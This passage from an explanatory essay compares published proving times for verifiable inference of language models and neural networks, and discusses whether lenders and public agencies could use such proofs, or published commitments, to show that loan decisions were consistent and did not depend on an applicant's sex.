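The hardware differed, so the rows are not directly comparable, but proving times have clearly fallen. ZKTorch's predecessor needed 3,601 seconds for the same model on the same hardware. In November 2026, *Sable* (2026) reported proofs for a model with 32 billion weights. Proving takes roughly 16 to 24 seconds per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes, at its published rates. This is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. Sable's proofs also cover every rounding step, so they would avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic that can undermine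 a proof about a loan network. But they are not zero-knowledge, so a lender could not rely on them to keep its model or an applicant's data secret.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where the developers gave a baseline, producing a proof made the model roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower. That is a lot of extra computation for a busy chatbot, but decisions about people often need only much smaller models. The networks that Biswas and Rajan tested had at most 318 neurons, so the computation required should not by itself prevent a lender from proving decisions made by a network that small.

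Such a proof would show a refused applicant that the lender had used the same network for her as for everyone else, but not that the network treats men and women alike. With roughly twice the computation, the lender could also prove that changing only her sex would not change the decision.

It is unclear whether any public body uses proofs of this kind for decisions about people. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes even the more practical systems for language models as "early-stage infrastructure". An agency can publish commitments to its program and records now, without waiting for these systems to improve. Doing so requires very few resources and would stop the agency from secretly changing either one after a complaint.
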